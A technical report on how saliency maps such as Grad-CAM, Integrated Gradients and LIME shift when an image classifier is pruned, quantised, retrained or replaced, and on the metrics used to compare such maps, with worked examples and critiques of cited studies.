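# How saliency maps change when a model's architecture changes

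## What a saliency map shows, and what it means to change the model

A saliency map is an array of numbers that gives the importance of each pixel or region of an image to one prediction by an image classifier. If a network labels a photograph "tiger cat", the map for that label should have high values on the parts of the photograph the label depended on, perhaps the stripes and the ears. People use such maps to find out why a network makes mistakes. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search engine, and found from its maps that it relied on face and hairstyle. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, it reached 90% accuracy on a more balanced test set, compared with 82% at test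 time for the first version.

A saliency map describes one network, and engineers often change their networks. They merge layers to make a model faster, delete weights to make it smaller, store weights with fewer bits, or replace the whole design with a newer one. In this report, the base model is the network before such a change, and the altered model is the network that results from it or replaces it. Anyone who trusted the base model's maps will want to know whether the altered model's maps mark the same parts of the image, and whether they should.

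### From pixels to a class score

A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixels, each with three colour values. A convolutional neural network passes this grid through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over its input. At every position, it multiplies the values under the filter by the filter's weights (numbers set by training) and adds up the products. It then usually replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Each filter produces one feature map, a grid with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink these grids, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each small window (max-pooling). Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, describe the usual design of the time as alternating convolution and max-pooling layers followed by a few fully connected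 layers, in which every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer.

The last layer gives one score $S_c$ for each class $c$, and the highest score decides the label. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, $P_c = e^{S_c} / \sum_d e^{S_d}$. Saliency methods mostly explain the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, note that a class's probability can also rise because the scores of other classes fall. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found implementations of Grad-CAM that use probabilities, so two maps that are both called Grad-CAM may explain different quantities.

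A network's architecture is its layers, their types and their connections. The architecture and weights together determine the network's function, the rule that turns any image into an output. Many combinations of architecture and weights compute the same function, and some saliency methods produce different maps for them.

### Methods that use only the output or its gradient

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's outputs. For images, the usual procedure is to divide the picture into patches of similar colour, blank out random subsets of them, and record the class score for each altered copy. LIME then fits a linear model that predicts the score from the patches still present, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each patch's coefficient is its importance. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, describe this as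 a local approximation to a complex decision surface. Because the subsets are random, two runs can produce somewhat different maps even when the network hasn't changed.

The plain gradient is the oldest gradient method in this group. A linear function approximates the class score near a given image $I_0$, $S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b$, where $w$ is the derivative of the score with respect to the pixels at $I_0$. Simonyan and colleagues measure each pixel's importance by the largest absolute value of $w$ across its three colour channels. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network. The map marks the pixels where a tiny change would change the score most.

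These maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives swung sharply on the way. Their method averages the maps of many noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\big(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

where $M_c$ is the plain gradient map and $\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$ is random Gaussian noise. They liked the results best with noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. They judged this by eye.

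Saturation is a separate trouble. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output depends on nothing except $x$. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, accumulates gradients along the straight line from a baseline input $x'$, for images usually a black one, to the actual input:

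$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions of all pixels add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

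Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients need only the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. Software computes this gradient by working backwards through the layers, but the result depends only on the function the network computes. Two networks that give the same output for every image therefore get the same maps, apart from differences due to SmoothGrad's random noise. Sundararajan and colleagues named this property implementation invariance.

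### Methods that reach into the layers

Guided backpropagation computes the plain gradient with one rule changed. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also blocks it wherever the signal itself is negative, which leaves only influences that raise the score and produces crisp maps. Springenberg and colleagues, who introduced the method, say the result is not a true gradient. It also depends on where in the network the ReLUs sit.

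Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a stock of relevance and passes it back layer by layer. In the basic rule, a unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed, which is its activation $a$ times the connecting weight $w$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

In layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the saliency map is the relevance that reaches the pixels. LRP needs every activation and weight between the model's output and the pixels, and practitioners choose different rules for different kinds of layer.

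Grad-CAM needs one inner layer, typically the last convolutional one. It computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$ in that layer, averages this gradient over the $Z$ positions of the grid to get one weight per feature map, and adds up the weighted feature maps:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

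The resulting map is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software enlarges it to the size of the image. Grad-CAM's predecessor, CAM, worked only on networks that average their last feature maps and feed the averages straight to the classifier. Using CAM on VGG-16 meant replacing the fully connected layers and retraining, which raised the classification error from 30.38% to 33.40%. The map then explained the altered network rather than the original.

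Grad-CAM++ changes how Grad-CAM weights the feature maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues imagine an object that activates 15 cells in one feature map, 4 in a second and 2 in a third, where each map has 80 cells. Plain averaging gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smaller patches are faint in the saliency map. Grad-CAM++ keeps only positive gradients and multiplies each by its own coefficient before summing, which makes the three weights equal in this example. On real networks the coefficients may make little difference. Lerma and Lucas computed them for VGG16 on 10,000 photographs and found nearly all close to one half, which makes Grad-CAM++ practically the same as Grad-CAM with positive gradients only. A few coefficients were huge, one about −1.4 million, because the formula divides by a number that can come close to zero. When that number is near zero, a slight change to the network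 could greatly alter the saliency map while hardly changing the output.

According to the overview of related methods in *MetaCAM* (2023), LayerCAM (by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues) multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient if the gradient is positive, and by zero otherwise. Because it doesn't average gradients over the map, the method can be used on earlier layers, which have finer grids.

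### The network families

Seven families of architecture recur in comparisons of saliency maps:

- VGG is a plain stack of small convolutions with pooling layers in between and large fully connected layers at the end.
- Inception runs convolutions of several sizes, and pooling, side by side within each module and joins the results.
- ResNet adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output through a shortcut.
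- DenseNet gives each layer the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.
- MobileNet, meant for phones, splits a convolution into a cheap filter for each channel and a step that mixes the channels.
- EfficientNet enlarges depth, width and image resolution together by fixed ratios.
- Vision transformers cut the image into square patches and mix information among all of them through an operation known as attention, mostly without convolutions.

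These differences affect the maps of the Grad-CAM group whatever evidence in the image the model uses. A final grid of 7 × 7 cells, common in ResNets, cannot produce the same map as one of 14 × 14. A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps at the end, so users must first arrange its patch vectors in a grid. The choice of layer also matters. In a 200-layer ResNet, Selvaraju and colleagues saw small differences between the maps of most neighbouring layers and larger ones where the network shrinks its grids.

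### Sorting the changes

Two facts about a change matter most for its maps: what it did to the function, and whether anyone trained the network again afterwards.

| Function | Not retrained | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Merging a normalisation layer into the convolution before it; rewriting a fully connected layer as an equivalent convolution | Two training runs that end in different weights for the same function |
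| Nearly unchanged | Storing weights with fewer bits (quantisation); deleting a few weights close to zero (light pruning) | Pruning plus a round of training to repair the damage; training a small network to copy a large one's outputs (distillation), where the copy is good |
| New | Overwriting weights with random numbers; heavy pruning | Training from another random start or on other data; replacing one family with another |

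The top right cell is mostly theoretical. Sundararajan and colleagues raise it because a network with more weights than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, but two real training runs hardly ever produce exactly the same function.

Calling a model unchanged also requires saying which output is unchanged. Adding the same image-dependent quantity to every class score changes the gradient of each score but not the softmax probabilities. A saliency map of a score may therefore change, even though a map of a probability should not.

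Accuracy is a poor guide to which row a change belongs in. Springenberg and colleagues replaced the max-pooling layers of a small network with convolutions and trained it. Its error on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with 10,000 test images, was 9.08%, against 9.74% with pooling. That is 908 errors against 974, so the number of images that only one of the networks gets right could be as low as 66 or as high as 1,882. Saliency maps can also change when the predicted labels don't. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, compared maps of chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning, a further round of training on the task. They kept only the 2,430 images, out of 3,354, that all three of their networks had classified correctly both times, and the maps still changed.

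### When a map should stay put

A change to the model that leaves its function the same should also leave the map the same, because the output still depends on the pixels in the same way. If the function changes, the map may change too, and it should when the output has come to depend on something else.

The middle row is harder because close outputs do not guarantee close gradients. Adding $0.001\sin(10^6 x)$ to a score changes the score by at most 0.001 but changes its derivative by up to 1,000. A plain gradient map of the altered model would then look entirely different. It would show the slope correctly but be of little use for explaining the evidence behind the score.

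Stability is how similar two maps are when the model changes. Faithfulness is how well one map marks what its own model's output depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images, measuring how much the model's score changed, ranking the patches by that change, and comparing the ranking with the map's. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, Grad-CAM reached 0.254 and guided backpropagation 0.168, neither of which is high. The test is also doubtful, because a photograph with a covered patch may resemble nothing in the training data, and the score may change for that reason alone.

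A saliency method can be perfectly stable across models and still be worthless, as it would be if it marked the centre of every image. Guided backpropagation comes close to this. Elangovan and Ting cite a 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues in which it acted as an edge detector, whatever the network had learned. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that its maps for "cat" and "dog" on one photograph were nearly identical. They showed 43 crowd workers guided backpropagation maps from images with exactly two kinds of object and asked which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 44.44% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. With Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, they were right 61.23% of the time.

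In a second experiment in the same paper, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, on images that both had classified correctly. They rated VGG-16 as more reliable, by an average of 1.27 on a scale from −2 to 2 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation alone. This fits less well with the edge-detector explanation, since maps that showed only the edges in the photograph should have given the workers no basis for preferring either network. Perhaps the architecture affects the maps even when the learned weights do not. AlexNet's first layer moves large filters four pixels at a time, while VGG-16's moves small ones one pixel at a time. That difference alone could change how crisp the edges look, but the experiment cannot establish whether it explains the ratings.

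Integrated Gradients itself makes the maps of different models somewhat alike. The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ depends only on the image and the baseline, so it is the same for every model. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero whatever the network. Smilkov and colleagues warn that multiplying by the image can add an edge that the gradients don't contain, and that edge can then appear in the maps of two models with little in common.

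Smoothing can also make saliency maps more stable. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proved upper limits on how far SmoothGrad maps move when the training data change and on how far they differ from the plain gradient. As the noise increases, the first limit shrinks towards zero and the second grows in proportion. They call closeness to the plain gradient fidelity, though the plain gradient may itself be unfaithful to the model. In their view, somebody debugging a misclassification should accept the less stable map, because debugging needs sensitivity to the particular network, while somebody looking for a general pattern in the data should prefer the smoother one.

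In the doctor and nurse example, a high similarity score between the old maps and the retrained network's maps would have been bad news. Either the network still depended on faces and hair, or the saliency method had failed to reflect that it no longer did. A low score is ambiguous too. The altered model may depend on other parts of the image, the saliency method may be erratic, or the similarity metric may penalize a difference that does not matter, such as a shift of a few pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to test saliency methods by experiment. They could not think of a test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method, or either of these from the side effects of altering the image.

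## How two saliency maps are compared

A similarity score between two saliency maps depends on several choices unrelated to either network, some of which researchers make before computing the score.

### Preparing the maps

Both maps need the same number of cells. Enlarging a Grad-CAM map from 7 × 7 cells to 224 × 224 pixels produces 50,176 values, but only 49 of them are independent, because each cell spreads over roughly a thousand pixels. If two such maps differ in one cell, a pixel-by-pixel metric counts about a thousand differences.

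Integrated Gradients also gives negative values to pixels that lower the class score. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, take the absolute value at every pixel and divide by the sum over the image. A pixel that counted strongly for a class in the base model and strongly against it in the altered model then looks unchanged. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) uses a stricter count, in which two models agree on a feature only if it is in the top K and has the same sign in both. Absolute values are enough to show which pixels matter, but signed values are needed to show whether those pixels still support the class.

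Min-max normalisation then stretches each map to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\tilde M_i = \frac{M_i - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Min-max scaling uses each map's own minimum and maximum, so it removes the map's overall strength. The two most extreme pixels also set the scale for all the others. If the maps are signed, scaling can move zero to a different value in each one. For example, if the base map runs from −1 to 3 and the altered map runs from −3 to 1, zero becomes 0.25 in the first and 0.75 in the second, so every pixel that neither model used now differs by 0.5. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value instead keeps zero at zero.

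Researchers also have to choose which class the maps explain. Ghorbani and colleagues explain the class with the highest score before softmax. If the base model predicts "tiger cat" and the altered model predicts "lynx", the two maps then explain scores for different classes and should differ. Using "tiger cat" for both models means both maps explain the same class, but the altered model's map then explains a score that did not determine that model's prediction.

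The usual solution is to compare maps only on images for which both models predict the same class. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, apply this rule to one model and two versions of an image, the second one rotated, shifted, brightened, compressed or noisy. They drop every pair whose predicted class changes and call the share that remains retention. They found that 34.5% of pairs remained on average after noise was added, and only 0.1% after a shift of 20 pixels. These figures need some caution because they conflict with a second table. That table puts average retention on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, at 63.3% over all five alterations, but the highest rates listed for the five average only 40.8%.

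The same rule applies to altered models, and retention matters just as much. A heavily pruned network may agree with its base model on only a few easy images, and a high similarity score on those would be weak evidence about the rest. When several altered models are compared, each pair keeps a different set of images. The filter that Elangovan and Ting applied to their chest X-rays avoids this problem by leaving one set of images for all networks, though a smaller one. Models can also agree on a label but differ greatly in confidence. A model that gives "tiger cat" a probability of 0.99 and one that gives it 0.51 both pass. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mention a limit on the change in confidence as a stricter option, but did not test it.

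### Differences and correlations

A tiny example makes the metrics easier to check. The base map has 4 × 4 cells, all zero except for a block of four ones in the top left corner. Four altered maps go with it:

- the same block at half brightness, so 0.5 in place of 1;
- the block moved one cell to the right;
- the block moved to the bottom right corner, clear of its old position;
- an empty map, with zeros everywhere.

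Mean squared error (MSE) averages the squared differences over all $N$ cells:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(A,B) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (A_i - B_i)^2$$

Mean squared error (MSE) is 0 for identical maps and at most 1 for maps with values between 0 and 1. The dimmed block differs by 0.5 in four cells, which gives $4 \times 0.25 / 16 = 0.0625$. The block that moved one cell differs by 1 in four cells, the two it left and the two it entered, so its error is 0.25. The block in the far corner gives 0.5. The empty map also differs by 1 in four cells, so it has the same error as the block that moved one cell. MSE can also be low for sparse maps that mark different areas. If each map marks 1% of the image and the marked areas do not overlap, the error is only 0.02.

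Pearson correlation removes the mean and the strength of each map before comparing them:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)(B_i-\bar B)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i-\bar A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (B_i-\bar B)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1. In the example, it is 1 for the dimmed block, 0.33 for the small shift and −0.33 for the far corner. Some papers use the same formula under another name; Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Improving explainable AI with patch perturbation-based evaluation pipeline*, call it normalised cross-correlation. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, class Pearson correlation as a relative measure and MSE as an absolute one. Multiplying both maps by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged but makes the MSE 100 times larger.

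The formula divides zero by zero when a map is empty, which happens in Grad-CAM whenever the weighted sum has no positive cell. Software may then skip the image, stop with an error or record a zero, and the average depends on which it does. Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, compared the Grad-CAM maps of a VGG19 network before and after storing its weights in 8 bits. They report a mean correlation of 0.982 with a standard deviation of 0.127, a wide spread for a mean so close to the maximum. Two images in a hundred with a correlation of 0, and the others at 1, would produce about the same figures. The average doesn't show whether any such images had empty maps or maps that really moved.

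Cosine similarity, one of the metrics in *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), is the same calculation without subtracting the means:

$$\cos(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i A_iB_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i A_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i B_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity also ignores strength, but a background shared by both maps raises it. Two maps of independent random noise, spread evenly between 0 and 1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 and a Pearson correlation of about 0. Cosine similarity cannot fall below 0 for maps without negative values, so the far corner scores 0 rather than the −0.33 it gets from Pearson correlation.

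Sun and colleagues add mutual information, which measures how well the values of one map predict the values of the other:

$$I(A,B) = \sum_{u,v} p(u,v)\log\frac{p(u,v)}{p(u)\,p(v)}$$

Here $p(u,v)$ is the share of pixels with value $u$ in one map and $v$ in the other. Mutual information ignores the direction of the relation, so it is as high as possible for a map that swaps the ones and zeros of the base map, even though that map marks exactly the pixels that the base map leaves unmarked and its Pearson correlation is −1.

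### Ranks and top pixels

Rank correlation replaces each pixel's value with its rank, from least to most salient, then computes Pearson correlation on the ranks. This helps when one pixel is extreme. Suppose the altered map equals the base map except for one background cell with a value of 10. Min-max normalisation shrinks the block to 0.1. Pearson correlation drops to 0.03, while rank correlation is still 0.77.

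The drawback of rank correlation is that it weights all pixels equally. In a map where most pixels are close to zero, the order of those pixels is largely accidental, yet they make up most of the sum. The treatment of exact ties also matters. Suppose two maps of 100 × 100 pixels contain only zeros, except for a row of ones at the top of the first map and at the bottom of the second. If tied pixels share their average rank, as they should, the correlation is −0.01. If the software instead ranks tied pixels by their position in the image, the empty areas of both maps receive almost the same ranks and the correlation is 0.94. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar obtain ranks by sorting twice, which gives tied pixels different ranks, so this error could distort their results for maps with large areas of exact zeros.

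Papers also report the result on different scales. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021), which compares explanations of text classifiers, replaces negative rank correlations with 0. Unrelated explanations then score above 0 on average, because chance negative correlations no longer cancel the positive ones. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar convert the correlation $\rho$ to $(\rho+1)/2$, so that 0.5 means no relation. Integrated Gradients scores 0.603 on ImageNet, which is a correlation of only 0.21, and LIME scores 0.582, which is a correlation of 0.16. They conclude that LIME preserves the ranking of importance comparatively well, because 0.582 is well above its SSIM of 0.342, but the unconverted correlation of 0.16 is below the SSIM.

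Kendall's rank correlation compares how two maps order each pair of features. *Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* describes it as the proportion of pairs that both maps put in the same order, but the standard version subtracts the proportion they put in opposite order, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

People who look at a saliency map mostly notice its brightest parts. Top-k IoU keeps only those:

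$$\mathrm{IoU}_k(A,B) = \frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(A)\cap \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}{|\mathrm{top}_k(A)\cup \mathrm{top}_k(B)|}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) runs from 0 to 1. With $k = 4$, the block that moved one cell shares two cells with the base block, out of six that either map marks, so the IoU is 0.33. For the block in the far corner, it is 0. For the empty map, the choice of four cells is arbitrary. Ghorbani and colleagues report the size of the intersection instead. If the intersection is a share $s$ of $k$, the IoU is $s/(2-s)$, so an overlap of 50% is equivalent to an IoU of 0.33.

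The choice of $k$ can greatly change the result. Rabbi and colleagues keep the top 20% of pixels. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar keep the top 100 values, or 0.07% of the 150,528 in a map with three colour channels. In a smooth Grad-CAM map, the top 100 can all lie within a single enlarged cell, and a slight tilt of the peak replaces most of the 100. Their Grad-CAM maps on ImageNet have a rank correlation of 0.93 on the ordinary scale, but a top-100 IoU of only 0.31.

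Elangovan and Ting use a threshold instead of a fixed $k$. They scale the maps to the range from 0 to 1 and mark every pixel above 0.2, so the two marked areas can differ in size. If the altered model's area lies wholly inside the base model's and is a quarter of its size, the IoU is only 0.25. With a low threshold, large areas can also overlap by chance. For example, two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of the image have an IoU of about 0.67. These effects may help explain why, in their fine-tuning results, IoU and Pearson correlation rank the three networks in opposite orders with both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 has the highest IoU (0.777) and the lowest correlation (0.220), while ResNet50V2 has the lowest IoU (0.519) and the highest correlation (0.403). Elangovan and Ting chose IoU as their main metric. If they had chosen correlation, they would have named a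 different network as the most stable.

A top-k score also does not indicate how faithful the maps are. *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* (2021) compared maps of clean images with maps of adversarial copies, which are slightly altered to mislead the network. The overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was unrelated to how well the maps fitted the network's predictions.

### How far a map has moved

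Once two marked areas no longer touch, top-k IoU is 0 whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the image. The centre of mass does register distance. It is the average position of all pixels, weighted by their saliency:

$$C(A) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(i,j)}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}, \qquad \Delta = \frac{\lVert C(A)-C(B)\rVert}{\sqrt{h^2+w^2}}$$

where $h$ and $w$ are the height and width of the map. Dividing by the diagonal, as Elangovan and Ting do, makes images of different sizes comparable. The displacement $\Delta$ is 0 when the centres coincide and always below 1. In the example, it is 0.18 for the small shift and 0.5 for the far corner. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this measure followed people's impression of how much a map had changed more closely than rank correlation or top-k intersection did.

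Two very different maps can still have the same centre. If the base map highlights a cat in the middle of the photograph and the altered map highlights the left and right edges equally, the displacement is 0. Weak saliency spread over the whole image in both maps also pulls their centres towards the middle and makes the displacement smaller.

Earth mover's distance handles the cat example better. It treats one map as a heap of sand and measures the least carrying needed to turn it into the other. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016), a study of metrics for models that predict where people look in a picture, describes it as the only metric in the study that grows with spatial distance. Comparisons of classifier maps seldom use it.

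### SSIM

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from the study of image quality. A small window moves over both maps, and at each position software computes the means $\mu$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ of the values inside it. Three terms compare these numbers:

$$l = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1}, \qquad c = \frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}, \qquad s = \frac{\sigma_{AB}+C_3}{\sigma_A\sigma_B+C_3}$$

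The luminance term $l$ compares average brightness, the contrast term $c$ compares how much the values vary, and the structure term $s$ compares their pattern. According to *Understanding SSIM* (2020), the structure term without its constant is simply the Pearson correlation inside the window. With the usual choice $C_3 = C_2/2$, the product of the three terms is

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + C_1)(2\sigma_{AB}+C_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+C_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2)}$$

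The score for the whole map is the average over all window positions, as *DSSIM* (2022) describes for floating-point data. It lies between −1 and 1, and only identical maps reach 1.

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) recommends an 11 × 11 pixel window that gives central pixels more weight, using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1.5. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar use a window of the same size but weight all pixels equally, so their scores are not strictly comparable with those from the recommended window.

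The constants prevent division by zero. The standard values are $C_1 = (0.01L)^2$ and $C_2 = (0.03L)^2$, where $L$ is the range of the data. For ordinary 8-bit images, $L$ is 255. For maps between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, so the constants are 0.0001 and 0.0009. For other data, *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) sets $L$ to the difference between the largest and smallest values across both images. A wrong $L$ can make the metric useless. If a program keeps $L = 255$ for maps between 0 and 1, the constants are much larger than the other terms in the formula, and the block in the far corner gets an SSIM of 0.99.

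With one window covering all 16 cells, the correct value for the far corner is −0.33. The base map has a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. Moving the block changes neither, so luminance and contrast are 1 and only the structure term changes. This term is the covariance divided by the variance. The covariance is 0.0625 for the small shift, which gives about 0.33, and −0.0625 for the far corner, which gives about −0.33. For the dimmed block, structure is 1, but luminance and contrast are each 0.80, which gives 0.64.

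| Altered map | MSE | Pearson, rank correlation | Cosine | Top-4 IoU | Centre shift | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half brightness | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 |
| One cell to the right | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Far corner | 0.5 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Empty | 0.25 | undefined | undefined | undefined | undefined | about 0 |

Min-max normalisation turns the dimmed block back into the base map, so its MSE becomes 0 and its SSIM becomes 1. The scores of the two moved blocks do not change, because those maps already run from 0 to 1. Removing a difference in scale is often desirable. For example, dividing all class scores by two halves every gradient but changes no predicted label, so the weaker map reflects no change in evidence. But normalisation would also rescale a map that was faint because the network had nearly stopped depending on the image. Noise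 with a largest value of 0.001 would be stretched to the full range from 0 to 1.

SSIM is closer to MSE than its formula suggests. *Understanding SSIM* cites an identity that splits the error inside a window into parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\sigma_{AB}+(\mu_A-\mu_B)^2$$

When the means are equal and the constants are negligible, $\mathrm{SSIM} = 1 - \mathrm{MSE}/(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)$, so SSIM measures error relative to how much the two maps vary. For the small shift, SSIM is $1 - 0.25/0.375 = 0.33$.

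That makes it very sensitive in dark, flat areas, which make up most of a saliency map. If the background is 0 in one map and 0.01 in the other, the luminance term there is 0.5. If the second value is 0.1 instead, the term falls to 0.01. Adding a small constant to one map can therefore bring SSIM close to zero across the background, while Pearson correlation stays the same. *Understanding SSIM* reports the same effect in ordinary pictures, where a black image and an image two grey levels brighter look alike to a person but get a low score.

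Exact zeros have the opposite effect, because all three terms equal 1 where both maps are empty. Suppose two maps of 224 × 224 pixels each mark a 20 × 20 square, and the squares are far apart. An 11 × 11 window overlaps either square at only 1,800 of the 50,176 positions and scores 1 at all the others, so the average is at least 0.96 even though the maps have no salient pixels in common. Smooth, coarse maps can also easily have high SSIM, while pixel-level noise lowers it even when the broad pattern is the same.

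### What to compare a score with

An SSIM of 0.6 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the scores the same procedure gives for maps that should agree and for unrelated maps.

Running the saliency method twice on the base model with the same image gives the upper limit for similarity between maps. Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients should return the same map both times, so any difference beyond rounding error points to a software fault. LIME and SmoothGrad sample randomly, which lowers the limit. If two LIME runs on the base model correlate at 0.7, then a correlation of 0.65 between the base and altered models is little evidence of a change in the network. Using the same random patches for both models removes much of this variation, but the result then depends on that one set of patches.

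The simplest lower limit comes from comparing two maps of pure noise. Two independent noise maps with values between 0 and 1 have a Pearson correlation and an SSIM of about 0, but their MSE is 0.17, which is better than the MSE for the block that moved by a single cell. For top-k IoU, the chance level depends on $k$. If each map marks a fraction $p$ of the pixels at random, the expected IoU is about $p/(2-p)$, or 0.11 for the top 20%. Rabbi and colleagues found an IoU of 0.143 between LIME maps of EfficientNet-B0 before and after conversion to 8 bits, which is barely above chance. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found an IoU of only 0.060 for Integrated Gradients, but they compared the top 100 of 150,528 values, so their score is about 180 times the chance level of 0.0003.

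Noise is often too easy a baseline to beat, because real maps are smooth and photographers usually put the object near the middle. The base model's map for a different image is a better baseline because it shares both properties. If the base model's maps of a cat and a lorry correlate at 0.5, then a correlation of 0.6 between two models' maps of the same cat is weak evidence that the two models' maps are similar.

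A fixed lower limit does not solve this problem. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) uses an SSIM of 0.5 as its lower limit, treating it as the midpoint between similar and dissimilar. But SSIM can go as low as −1, and unrelated maps can score from about 0, for noise, to 0.96, for small squares on an empty background. For its upper limit, the study compared pairs of separately trained U-Nets, which outline the abnormality directly, and measured an SSIM of 0.976 on scans for collapsed lungs. These outlines leave most of the image empty, which probably raises the score, so ordinary saliency maps may be unlikely to reach it even if they are equally consistent.

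When the altered model comes from new training, the comparison also needs a retrained copy of the original, with the same architecture and training data but a different random start. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) compared two independently trained InceptionV3 networks with each other, and an InceptionV3 with a DenseNet121. Even the two InceptionV3 networks produced considerably different maps. Suppose maps from two ResNets trained from different random starts correlate at 0.60, and maps from a ResNet and a DenseNet at 0.55. A new random start alone would then account for most of the gap between 0.55 and 1, but someone who saw only the second number might attribute the whole gap to the new architecture. A single retrained copy gives only one same-architecture pair, which may be unusual. Five copies give ten pairs, enough to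 see whether a difference of 0.05 is larger than the ordinary variation between training runs.

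## Same architecture, different weights: randomisation and retraining

Randomising a network's weights, or retraining it from a new starting point, changes the weights but keeps the architecture. Randomisation shows how much of a saliency map appears without any learning. Retraining shows how much maps differ between networks that learned the same task about equally well. Comparisons between architectures need both measurements, because either effect can make two maps look more or less alike than the architectures alone would.

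### Overwriting the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a method explains what a network has learned, its map should change greatly when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layers cumulatively, from the output layer down to the one nearest the input, and computed a new map after each step. In independent randomisation, they randomised a single layer and left the others as trained, which shows how much a map depends on that layer. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps* later applied the cascading test to medical scans.

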